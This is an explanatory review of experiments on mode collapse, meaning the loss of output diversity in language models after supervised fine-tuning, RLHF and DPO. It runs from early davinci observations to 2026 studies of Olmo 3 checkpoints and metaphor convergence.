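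The clearest result was that text-davinci-003 did not have text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 on janus's first number prompt, which ended with "Ok, the integer is". On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researcher later called that finding weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 appeared not to answer this prompt with a plain number from 0 to 100.

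The post reports no consistent order of entropy among the models across four number prompts. Two came from janus's post. The other two imitated a Python session and a command-line session in which a program was about to print a random integer. The researcher chose these formats because they looked nothing like instruction-tuning data, and invited readers to find examples of collapse in them.

That choice makes the overall result less surprising, because janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session. Half of the rerun's prompts therefore tested formats in which nobody expected much collapse. On janus's own two prompts, the researcher agreed that the tuning of text-davinci-002 seemed to have caused the collapse.

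The entropy figures also have wide margins, because OpenAI's interface did not return the probability of every token. The researcher drew bars up to the highest possible entropy, which assumes that the unseen probability was spread evenly over the remaining numbers. If the interface returned five numbers at 8 percent each, the other 60 percent could be spread over all 96 remaining integers or concentrated on as few as eight, since none can exceed 8 percent. The effective number of options could then be anywhere from 13 to 58. If one number had 70 percent, the effective number could be at most 7. The method can therefore detect severe collapse, such as the preference for 97, but it cannot rank models whose answers are moderately spread out.

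### The lawyer story again

The researcher also gave davinci the greentext about LaMDA's lawyer, in which text-davinci-002 had nearly always made the narrator leave. The prompt stopped at a line in which the narrator reminds someone that machines are not people, and the researcher didn't think the prompt mentioned leaving. The narrator left in six of the first ten completions, usually within a few lines. Three others got stuck repeating a character's complaint that the narrator was "a slave to the status quo", and the remaining one did neither.

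janus had treated the leaving as an oddity of the tuned model, but a model without instruction tuning often wrote it too. Leaving is one of the easiest ways to end a story about an argument, so it may not be an effect of tuning.

But the temperature was 0.3, which makes any model's most likely continuation even more likely. If leaving had a probability of 40 percent at some point in the story, and six other developments had 10 percent each, a temperature of 0.3 would raise the probability of leaving to 94 percent. The low temperature may also explain the repetition. The test therefore indicates that leaving was one of davinci's likelier continuations, but gives little evidence of how often davinci would produce it at a temperature of 1. The sample is also very small, and six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent. The post has no completions from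 text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003 under the same conditions, and davinci was not the base of either.

### Would a KL penalty protect variety?

The researcher suggested that RLHF might do less damage than fine-tuning because it usually includes a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. The post supports this with a mathematical bound showing that as the KL divergence between two models approaches zero, so does the difference in their entropies. The researcher conceded that the constants in the bound might be too large for it to matter in practice.

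The argument is quite good for random numbers. If the SFT model, which serves as the reference, spreads its answers evenly over 101 integers and the reward model scores them all equally, switching to a single number gains no reward and produces a divergence of ln 101, or 4.6. At β = 0.05 that reduces the reward by 0.23, so training should preserve the even spread. The argument is weaker for stories, because the reward model probably does score some endings higher, and small differences in score can outweigh the penalty. If the SFT model already answers 97 most of the time, the penalty will discourage training from changing that.

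In the comments, the researcher argued that RLHF doesn't need special measures to prevent collapse, citing a paper from the AI company Anthropic which they said mentions in passing that the KL penalty might be irrelevant. That would also undercut the post's own explanation that the penalty kept text-davinci-003's numbers varied. Another possible explanation is a step OpenAI described in the InstructGPT announcement, which mixed some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. Gwern said in the discussion that this would work much like a KL penalty, and the researcher agreed that it probably mattered. It is unclear whether OpenAI used it for text-davinci-003.

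The post also takes the result as evidence against the idea that FeedME had copied its stock answers from RLHF models, on the grounds that if text-davinci-003 lacks these answers, samples from RLHF models generally lack them too. This inference is weak because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after text-davinci-002. The samples almost certainly came from earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

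### The GPT-4 addendum

OpenAI released its GPT-4 technical report after the researcher had written the post but before it went up. The researcher added a paragraph about one contrary finding in the report, that the RLHF version of GPT-4 was poorly calibrated and had lower entropy in its answers to test questions.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 70 percent are correct 70 percent of the time. Suppose a model assigns 70 percent to the top option in a four-option multiple-choice question and 10 percent to each of the others. The entropy is 1.36 bits. If tuning raises the top option to 97 percent and lowers the others to 1 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. If the top option is still right only 70 percent of the time on such questions, the tuned model has also become overconfident.

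This is evidence that an RLHF model can be more certain than it should be, and it comes from a far larger model than those in the rerun. It bears only indirectly on mode collapse, because a test question has one correct answer, unlike a request for a story, which has many acceptable ones. Comparing a base model with a finished RLHF model also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any supervised fine-tuning that came before it.

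Given this and the over-optimized models, the researcher concluded only that mode collapse was less clear-cut than people on LessWrong generally believed, and that there was no strong argument that RLHF should cause more of it than fine-tuning does. The evidence supports this conclusion but not the title's slightly stronger claim, because failing to find a difference on a handful of prompts is weak evidence that none exists.

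### Gwern's objection

Gwern was unconvinced, mainly because of poetry. Gwern spent a few hours generating waka, a short unrhymed Japanese verse form, and got no usable poems from text-davinci-003. Its poems all read like greeting cards, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and even verse forms. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. For the two tuned models, this is roughly the opposite of the ranking suggested by the number prompts.

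Gwern argued that the rerun had measured the wrong thing. Next-token entropy can be high even if every continuation leads to the same outcome. A chess grandmaster facing a weak player may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, the model that ended every story with a wedding party might have had ordinary next-token entropy. Gwern proposed measuring longer stretches of text, or comparing whole samples by the distance between their embeddings.

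The researcher had already tried OpenAI's embedding model but gave up on it because it put large distances between completions that were plainly similar. The researcher also said the post was not meant to call janus's results wrong, and asked whether Gwern thought both tuned models collapsed, but on different prompts. Gwern answered that text-davinci-002 did collapse, but that its collapse was easier to overcome, since a better prompt or a few examples usually fixed the mediocre verse it wrote by default.

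The objection is sound for stories and poems. It doesn't apply to the result about 97, because the answer there is a single number, and the entropy of that number captures all the variety in the answer. The two sides were measuring different things, so they could both be right. RLHF may have made text-davinci-003's choice of integers more varied while making its poems less so.

Gwern's own evidence is a set of impressions of an unstated number of poems. Gwern judged the poems partly on whether they were usable, which mixes quality with variety. Such impressions can also change. Gwern at first found GPT-4 much easier to steer away from its default style, but withdrew the remark in a later edit, unsure whether OpenAI's updates had made the model worse or the first impression had been too favorable.

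### The original models are gone

Nobody can now settle the dispute by running more prompts through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. An earlier notice for code-davinci-002, dated 20 March 2023, the day of the rerun, set its shutdown for three days later. A commenter under the post noticed that the base model was about to be shut down.

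Microsoft ran its own copies of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002 for some customers of its Azure cloud service. It set 5 July 2024 as the date these copies would stop responding (*Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*).

A model called davinci-002, easily confused with both davinci and text-davinci-002, remained available for longer. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a replacement for the original base models, so repeating the tests on it would not have counted as a replication. It too was due to shut down, on 28 September 2026, and OpenAI's more recent list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes it. Unless OpenAI releases the old models, the probabilities and completions that people saved in 2022 and 2023 are the only evidence of how those models behaved.

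## Experiments that trained models to compare tuning methods

Researchers who train their own models know how they were trained, and can start several models from the same base and change only the tuning. Kirk and colleagues did this in October 2023, citing janus's post as speculation that nobody had yet tested rigorously.

### Three ways to get a summary

Most of their diversity results concern summaries of Reddit posts. The base model was LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The SFT model learned to imitate the summaries that accompany about 120,000 posts. The RLHF model was a copy of the SFT model further trained with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The third method, best-of-16, generates 16 summaries of a post with the SFT model and outputs the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no further training, but generating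 each final summary takes 16 times as much computation.

RLHF improved summary quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model's summaries beat the reference summaries more often than the SFT model's did, on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarize. Best-of-16 summaries beat the references even more often.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of LLaMA 7B before tuning. They mainly compared RLHF with SFT, which shows what reinforcement learning adds to the loss of variety but not how much SFT had already removed. janus's claim compared tuned models with their base models, so this experiment tests only part of it.

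The training data may help explain why their instruction-following models showed no such difference. Text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, generated the SFT examples. If its answers were already narrow, the SFT model would have learned to give narrow answers too, and RLHF would have had little variety left to remove.

### Sixteen summaries of one post

For repeated summaries of a single post, sampled at temperature 1, the RLHF version of LLaMA scored much lower than the SFT version on distinct n-grams and embedding distance. The NLI scores hardly differed. The LLaMA results appear only as charts, but Kirk and colleagues printed figures for OPT, an older Meta family that they tuned in a similar way at five sizes. These are the semantic diversity scores:

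| OPT size (parameters) | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In the biggest OPT model, the per-input n-gram score also fell, from 0.79 to 0.07. Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 0.06, because only one n-gram in sixteen would be new. So for a given input, this model seems to have written nearly the same summary almost every time.

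OPT's NLI scores also fell sharply, unlike LLaMA's. The two sets of scores are on visibly different scales, so it is hard to say whether RLHF reduced logical variety.

Some of the loss of variety may be harmless. A summary leaves less room for variety than a story does, and some of the SFT model's 16 summaries may have differed only because they were bad.

### Summaries of different posts

The across-input differences were much smaller, but Kirk and colleagues believed they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF causes across-input mode collapse.

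The evidence that RLHF reduces across-input diversity more than SFT is thin. In LLaMA, the gap between the two was only a few hundredths. In OPT, it was 0.10 at the smallest size and had disappeared at the largest, although the paper describes the RLHF models as consistently less diverse on this measure. The largest OPT model had the lowest per-input diversity but no across-input loss. Unlike Christiano's wedding-party model, it repeated itself within each prompt but not across prompts.

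### What best-of-16 separates

Comparing RLHF with best-of-16 can show whether the reward model's scores are enough to reduce variety, or whether the loss comes from training the language model on them. Both methods use the same reward model, so if its scores alone made the summaries alike, the best-of-16 summaries should be alike too.

In LLaMA, picking the best of 16 samples gave across-input diversity similar to or higher than that of SFT on n-gram and embedding measures. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model cannot fully explain RLHF's loss of across-input diversity. In OPT, picking the best of several samples slightly reduced this diversity, with semantic scores of 0.71 or 0.72 compared with 0.73 or 0.74 for SFT.

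However, best-of-16 also applies the reward model's preferences more weakly. A response can win only if it is among the 16 samples, so selection can raise its probability by a factor of 16 at most. That limits the KL divergence from the SFT model to ln 16, or 2.8. The scale on the chart of this divergence during RLHF training goes up to 15, so the RLHF model probably moved much further. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of optimization from the effect of the amount. It also provides little evidence about the much larger loss of per-input variety, because the printed per-input scores cover only SFT and RLHF.

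### A heavier KL penalty

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* suggested that the KL penalty might protect variety. In theory it should, because at β = 1 a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by only about 1.6, compared with the 22,000 calculated for β = 0.05.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a heavier penalty preserves variety by training LLaMA summarizers with β at 0.01, 0.5 and 1 as well as their usual 0.05. Contrary to the prediction, heavier penalties gave lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. The researchers did not explain why. A very heavy penalty should leave the SFT model and its variety intact, so the cause is probably something in how PPO training works in practice. A developer can't count on a higher β to preserve variety.

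### Single tokens and whole answers

Kirk and colleagues measured finished texts, whereas janus had relied largely on token probabilities. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models and measured both at each step of tuning. They found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect token-level and output-level diversity differently.

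Either token entropy or the variety of whole answers can be high while the other is low. The wedding stories in the first section had high token entropy and a single plot. A model that picks one of 16 equally likely first tokens and then writes 49 more with complete certainty has an average entropy of only 0.08 bits per token, but it has 16 different answers. High token probabilities in the middle of an answer, such as those in janus's screenshots, are therefore compatible with a fair amount of variety if the opening is still uncertain. A study of one kind of diversity also can't establish which stage of tuning reduces the other.

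### How imitation removes alternatives

The usual SFT loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the example responses, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explained in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* how training on this loss can reduce the variety of a model's output. Each training step raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. If the example reads "I like coffee", the step makes "tea" less likely, although "tea" would also have been a good choice.

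In their numerical example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. One step changes the tokens' scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, each multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, five such steps raise the third token's probability from 20 to 84 percent and cut the effective number of options from 3.6 to 1.8. If no training example has one of the other tokens in that position, further steps keep pushing the third token's probability toward 100 percent.

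Li and colleagues proposed an alternative called GEM. In its simplest form, each step takes probability only from the token the model currently ranks as most likely, and training stops once the token from the training data holds that rank. In the example, this would leave the first three tokens at roughly 30 percent each. They tested the full method on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat cross-entropy by 5 points on chat and 8 points on code when the model could make repeated attempts.

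Lost variety hurts performance when a model gets several attempts at a problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 30 percent and its pass@10 is 97 percent. If tuning makes it always solve half the problems and never the other half, pass@1 rises to 50 percent but pass@10 falls to 50 percent. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports this kind of tradeoff during SFT on reasoning tasks. Pass@1 improved but pass@k fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

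### Larger models before and after SFT

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Klypa and Cherednichenko mainly compare base models with their SFT versions, a comparison missing from Kirk's experiment. They note that O'Mahony and colleagues had worked mainly with the smaller models of one family, Pythia. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had received no earlier post-training. The training data was Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses that text-davinci-003 had written.

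The study measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt from 0 to 100. Lower scores mean more variety. The table gives results for the three models without earlier post-training. TOFU is the study's own replacement for cross-entropy.

| Model | Stories: base | Stories: SFT | Stories: TOFU | Short prompts: base | Short prompts: SFT | Short prompts: TOFU |
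|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap between stories and more than tripled it on short prompts. The other three models followed the same pattern, except that Qwen-3-8B's stories became slightly more varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to its earlier post-training, because the model kept trying to reason step by step without being told to.

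SFT also improved the writing. A language model judge gave the base Mistral model's stories 3.9 out of 5 for quality and the SFT version's 4.8, so part of the base model's variety was probably just worse text. But Mistral trained with TOFU scored 4.6 with almost as little overlap as the base model, so the stories could improve without nearly as much repetition as ordinary SFT produced.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the loss of variety. A model may neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it may forget alternatives that it learned in its original training. TOFU counters neglect by giving less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, and it counters forgetting by borrowing from GEM. Each part increased variety when used alone, which makes the explanation plausible. The result isn't conclusive, because either part might simply make the probabilities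 more even, regardless of what had made them uneven.

Extra variety also helped in mathematics when the model had several attempts at each problem. On one set of grade-school problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B found a correct answer in at least one attempt 88.0 percent of the time when tuned with TOFU and 81.7 percent when tuned with cross-entropy. However, its average attempt was correct less often with TOFU (46.8 percent) than with cross-entropy (60.1 percent).

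The main weakness is that Self-BLEU measures wording, so the table cannot show whether the stories also lost variety of plot.

### Too little variety or too much

A September 2026 paper reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of the people or data it is supposed to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

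$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose people choose among four survey answers in proportions of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.30. If a model gives those answers with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, two of its responses match with probability 0.52. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the people's, 0.52/0.30, or about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's do, and below 1 they vary more.

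The ratio can go wrong even if training has no bias towards any answer. Suppose the right split is 50–50, but small training sets leave half of all models at 70–30 and the other half at 30–70. The average over models is right, but each model is too narrow, with a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Skobelev and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Random error and systematic error both add to the expected collisions, while a third term, which depends on how the systematic error lines up with the target, can add or subtract. A model that starts too even can therefore remain too varied after a little training.

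In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys.

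The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level. On one survey, its ratio rose to 2.22 with small training sets and fell back with larger ones. A small amount of SFT can therefore cause a collapse that more of the same SFT reverses.

Skobelev and colleagues also had the same four models write 32 solutions to each of a large set of coding problems, then compared the structure of these programs with that of solutions people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models were too repetitive and both Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

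The paper also proves a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where *p* is the target and *q* the model. A model that imitates its target closely enough must therefore have about the right variety. This is useful for a survey answer, which is a single choice. It is nearly useless for long texts, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.005 per token, a 200-token story already has a divergence of 1, and the formula then allows any collision probability at all. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that the answers are right, since a model could have the correct spread with the wrong favourites.

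### Different yardsticks

The two 2026 results are compatible because Klypa and Cherednichenko compare the tuned model with its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the training target. If a base model has ten common story endings and the example stories have four, a model that learns the examples perfectly will have less variety than the base model but will match the training target exactly.

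The data also differed. Many people answered each survey question, so the model saw conflicting answers to nearly the same prompt. In Li's terms, "tea" loses probability when an example has "coffee" but regains it when another has "tea". Instruction datasets such as Alpaca usually give one response per instruction, so a model can learn that several answers are acceptable only by generalizing from similar prompts.

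It remains unclear whether ordinary SFT on instructions makes a model narrower than its training examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that a different loss preserves more variety with the same data, but they don't show which loss comes closest to matching the variety in the data. To find out, someone would have to collect many responses to each instruction and measure their variety before training on them.

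### What this implies for FeedME

The experiments make it quite plausible that a model trained by FeedME, as text-davinci-002 was, would produce output with little variety even without reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT made larger models much more repetitive, even without FeedME's rating filter. More training data would not have corrected the filter's effect because, by Skobelev's argument, it would have brought the model closer to the variety of the filtered examples rather than that of human writing.

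Small samples could also explain the random numbers, which the filter alone could not easily explain. Suppose the training data contained only ten answers to requests for a random number from 0 to 100, all drawn fairly. A model that reproduced those ten answers would have, on average, about 9 effective options instead of 101 (counting options as 1 divided by the collision probability), and chance would determine which numbers it gave most often. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such examples there were, so this is only a possibility.

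Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from several different models can preserve more variety in the output. FeedME's samples came from a mix of earlier models, which should have helped if those models wrote differently from one another but may have helped very little if OpenAI had tuned them all in similar ways.

Kirk et al.'s results don't show whether text-davinci-003 should have been narrower than text-davinci-002. Their SFT model was trained on ordinary summaries rather than on a model's own highly rated samples, so it probably started with more variety than a FeedME model would have. A fair test would train one model on top-rated samples and another with RLHF, using the same base model and the same raters for both.

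## Variety measured across released training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The developers of the open Olmo models publish one after each stage of post-training, so other researchers can measure how much variety each stage removes. These models went through far more training than the models in most experiments. One version of Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million SFT examples, compared with about 120,000 in Kirk's summarization experiment. But researchers can't change how the released models were trained, and the stages differ in data as well as in method.

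### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, arithmetic, code, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT examples came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards. The six RL-Zero models were trained only with RL, applied directly to the base model.

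The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row continues from Think's SFT result, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think-SFT checkpoint and not from the base model. Diversity fell from 100 to 38 percent in Think's SFT, rose to 62 percent in Instruct's SFT, and then fell to 39 percent with DPO and 34 percent with RL. The rise fits the argument of Skobelev and colleagues that SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, which can increase variety if the model starts out less varied than the examples.

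The tasks also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Measured from the base model, Instruct lost more variety in DPO than in SFT on only six of the 15 tasks. On one set of news summaries, SFT removed 20 points and DPO removed 53. On stories, SFT removed 49 and DPO removed 9. On grade-school arithmetic, DPO added 21 points and RL then removed 37.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because the training changed the model so little. A language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's about half the time. On the arithmetic problems, the first four RL-Zero versions were right 50 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. Longer training on code changed one version much more, raising its first-try success on a set of coding problems from 1.6 to 66.5 percent. That version's semantic diversity fell on summaries, stories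 and other open-ended tasks, but usually by less than 10 percent.

### Many wordings, one meaning

Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers were roughly as varied as two unrelated ones. On open-ended tasks, the n-gram score usually rose at the same time. For prompts about contested topics, Think's n-gram score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

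A few outputs printed in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) show how both can happen. Asked for a metaphor involving time, Olmo 3 7B wrote after SFT that time is a river "quietly carving the depths of our lives". After DPO the river was "unchainable, relentless", and after RL it was "silent, relentless". The wording changes, though some words recur, and all three outputs describe time as a river.

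Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the answers of Think's two teacher models cover only a small part of the possible answers, so a model that imitates them would learn a narrow range of content. But the teachers word similar points differently from one answer to the next, so imitating them can leave word choice fairly open. This explanation is plausible but untested. The pattern doesn't hold on grade-school arithmetic and algebra, where Think's wording became more uniform too.

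### Removed errors and true narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct outputs alone, using prompts with at least two correct outputs. If tuning only removes errors, variety should fall across all outputs but stay the same among correct ones. A fall among correct outputs means that the correct answers have become more alike.

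The last column of this table divides the drop in variety among correct outputs by the drop among all outputs, using the paper's printed averages for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share that is true narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
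| Grade-school arithmetic | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different shares: 83 percent for instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP and less than 10 percent for HumanEval. The order is much the same, but the MBPP figures differ enough that the exact shares deserve little weight.

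The HumanEval figure may also understate the narrowing. The base model solved few of these problems, and those for which it wrote at least two correct programs were probably the easiest, where correct programs tend to look alike anyway. The figure therefore compares the base model's programs for easy problems with the tuned model's programs for nearly all the problems.

True narrowing makes it less useful to take the most common of several answers. On grade-school arithmetic, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93 percent. Think had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49 percent of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its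 accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

This split isn't possible for stories and contested questions, because they have no answer key. Stories from Think and Instruct beat the base model's in more than 97 percent of the judge's comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing, though nobody has measured how much.

### Answers without the reasoning

Think models write reasoning before every answer, and this reasoning could itself make the answers more similar. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer straight away. They always removed any reasoning before scoring the answers.

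They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not the format. Their numbers support this for most tasks. On stories, semantic diversity rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model, and on HumanEval it fell.

The three summarization tasks contradict the claim. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, where the base model had 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 and 0.09 to 0.17 on the two sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. On Reddit posts, they beat the reference summaries 13 percent of the time, down from 38 percent, so part of the recovered variety may come from poor summaries. The model also wasn't trained to answer without reasoning. The test shows that reasoning isn't the main cause of the collapse on most tasks, but it doesn't rule that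 out for every task.

### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the data, because both lines went through the same kinds of training in the same order. They advise developers who want variety to draw SFT examples from more than two teacher models. Schaffelder and Gatt's results with text from several models are consistent with this advice.

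The Olmo 3 comparison alone can't establish this. Besides the number of teachers, the two SFT datasets differ in which teachers they used and in whether the examples contain reasoning or calls to outside programs. The DPO data also differ. Instruct had two rounds of SFT and Think had one, so Instruct's higher diversity after SFT could come from the second round as much as from the breadth of the examples. The shared Think-SFT stage may also help explain why the two lines ended up so close together.

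All 13 models come from one family and are the same size. Several of the test sets, including HumanEval and the algebra and geometry problems, overlap with the training data, although the same patterns appeared on tasks with almost no overlap. Isolating the effect of the teachers would require training the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from many.

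### Stories, and a larger loss from DPO

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the training stages. They took 53 story premises, each with at least 50 human-written stories, from a collection of Reddit writing forum posts compiled before chatbots were common. Every model wrote 50 stories per premise, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings kept the base models on task but also added some variety that wasn't the models' own.

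In all five model families tested, the tuned version's stories were less diverse than the base model's. They were usually even less diverse when the prompt used the chat format from tuning instead of plain text. For OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, two predecessors of Olmo 3, the researchers could also test each training stage. SFT reduced diversity, DPO reduced it much more, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect.

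The finding about DPO rests mainly on two measures that compare the model's stories with the human ones, pooled over all the premises. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the region the model's stories cover in embedding space. MAUVE scores how closely the two collections match. Both drop if the model's stories become more alike, but they can also drop if DPO gives the stories a polished style that Reddit writers don't have, even if the stories still differ from one another. The measured effect of DPO may therefore include a change of style as well as a loss of variety.

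Peeperkorn and colleagues also propose a way to get some variety back, which they call conformative decoding. It runs the tuned model and its base model side by side. At each step, top-p sampling first picks the tokens that the tuned model considers likely enough. For those tokens only, the decoder mixes the two models' probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \gamma \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

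The experiments used a γ of 0.5, which gives both models equal weight. Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens 80, 12 and 6 percent and the base model gives them 30, 30 and 20 percent. The mixture gives them about 62, 24 and 14 percent.

The method increased per-prompt diversity in four of the five families, with Llama 3.1 8B as the exception, and the quality measure held steady. The formula limits the gains, which the researchers call modest. If the tuned model assigns one token 97 percent probability, a top-p setting of 0.95 removes all the others before the base model can affect the choice. The method would not have changed the near-certain tokens that janus found in text-davinci-002. Running two models also takes extra computation.

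### Whether the favourites were there before tuning

Fortier and colleagues ask whether tuning creates the sameness or only brings it out. After each tuning stage, they sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open family. The average similarity between responses was already high after SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, it was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after RL. In Tülu 3 8B, the corresponding figures were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.81.

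The paper calls the later increases in similarity modest, which is too mild for Tülu, where the step from 0.71 to 0.80 removed about a third of the semantic diversity left after SFT. The comparison also had no base model, so it can't show how much diversity SFT itself removed. Other researchers had collected the requests because models tend to answer them alike, which makes high similarity less surprising.

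To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. They then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The training data had no metaphors on these topics, but the tuned model often reused the same images, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 percent of the metaphors.

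Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the new example used the metaphor the model already used most, that metaphor's average share rose to 69 percent. When the example compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model never adopted the comparison. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

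Their follow-up goes against the second half of that conclusion. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies, which is less than one percent of a small dataset. Commercial datasets can easily contain a stock phrase far more often. A better reading is that SFT strengthens a model's existing tendencies with very little data and needs somewhat more to create new ones.

The most direct evidence comes from base models. With a plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's completions were varied and often untidy. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87 percent of its completions used a river. The most common image was a thief in both Olmo 3 (85 percent) and Qwen3 (76 percent). Other topics were less uniform, and the most common image for nostalgia did not exceed 31 percent in any of the three models.

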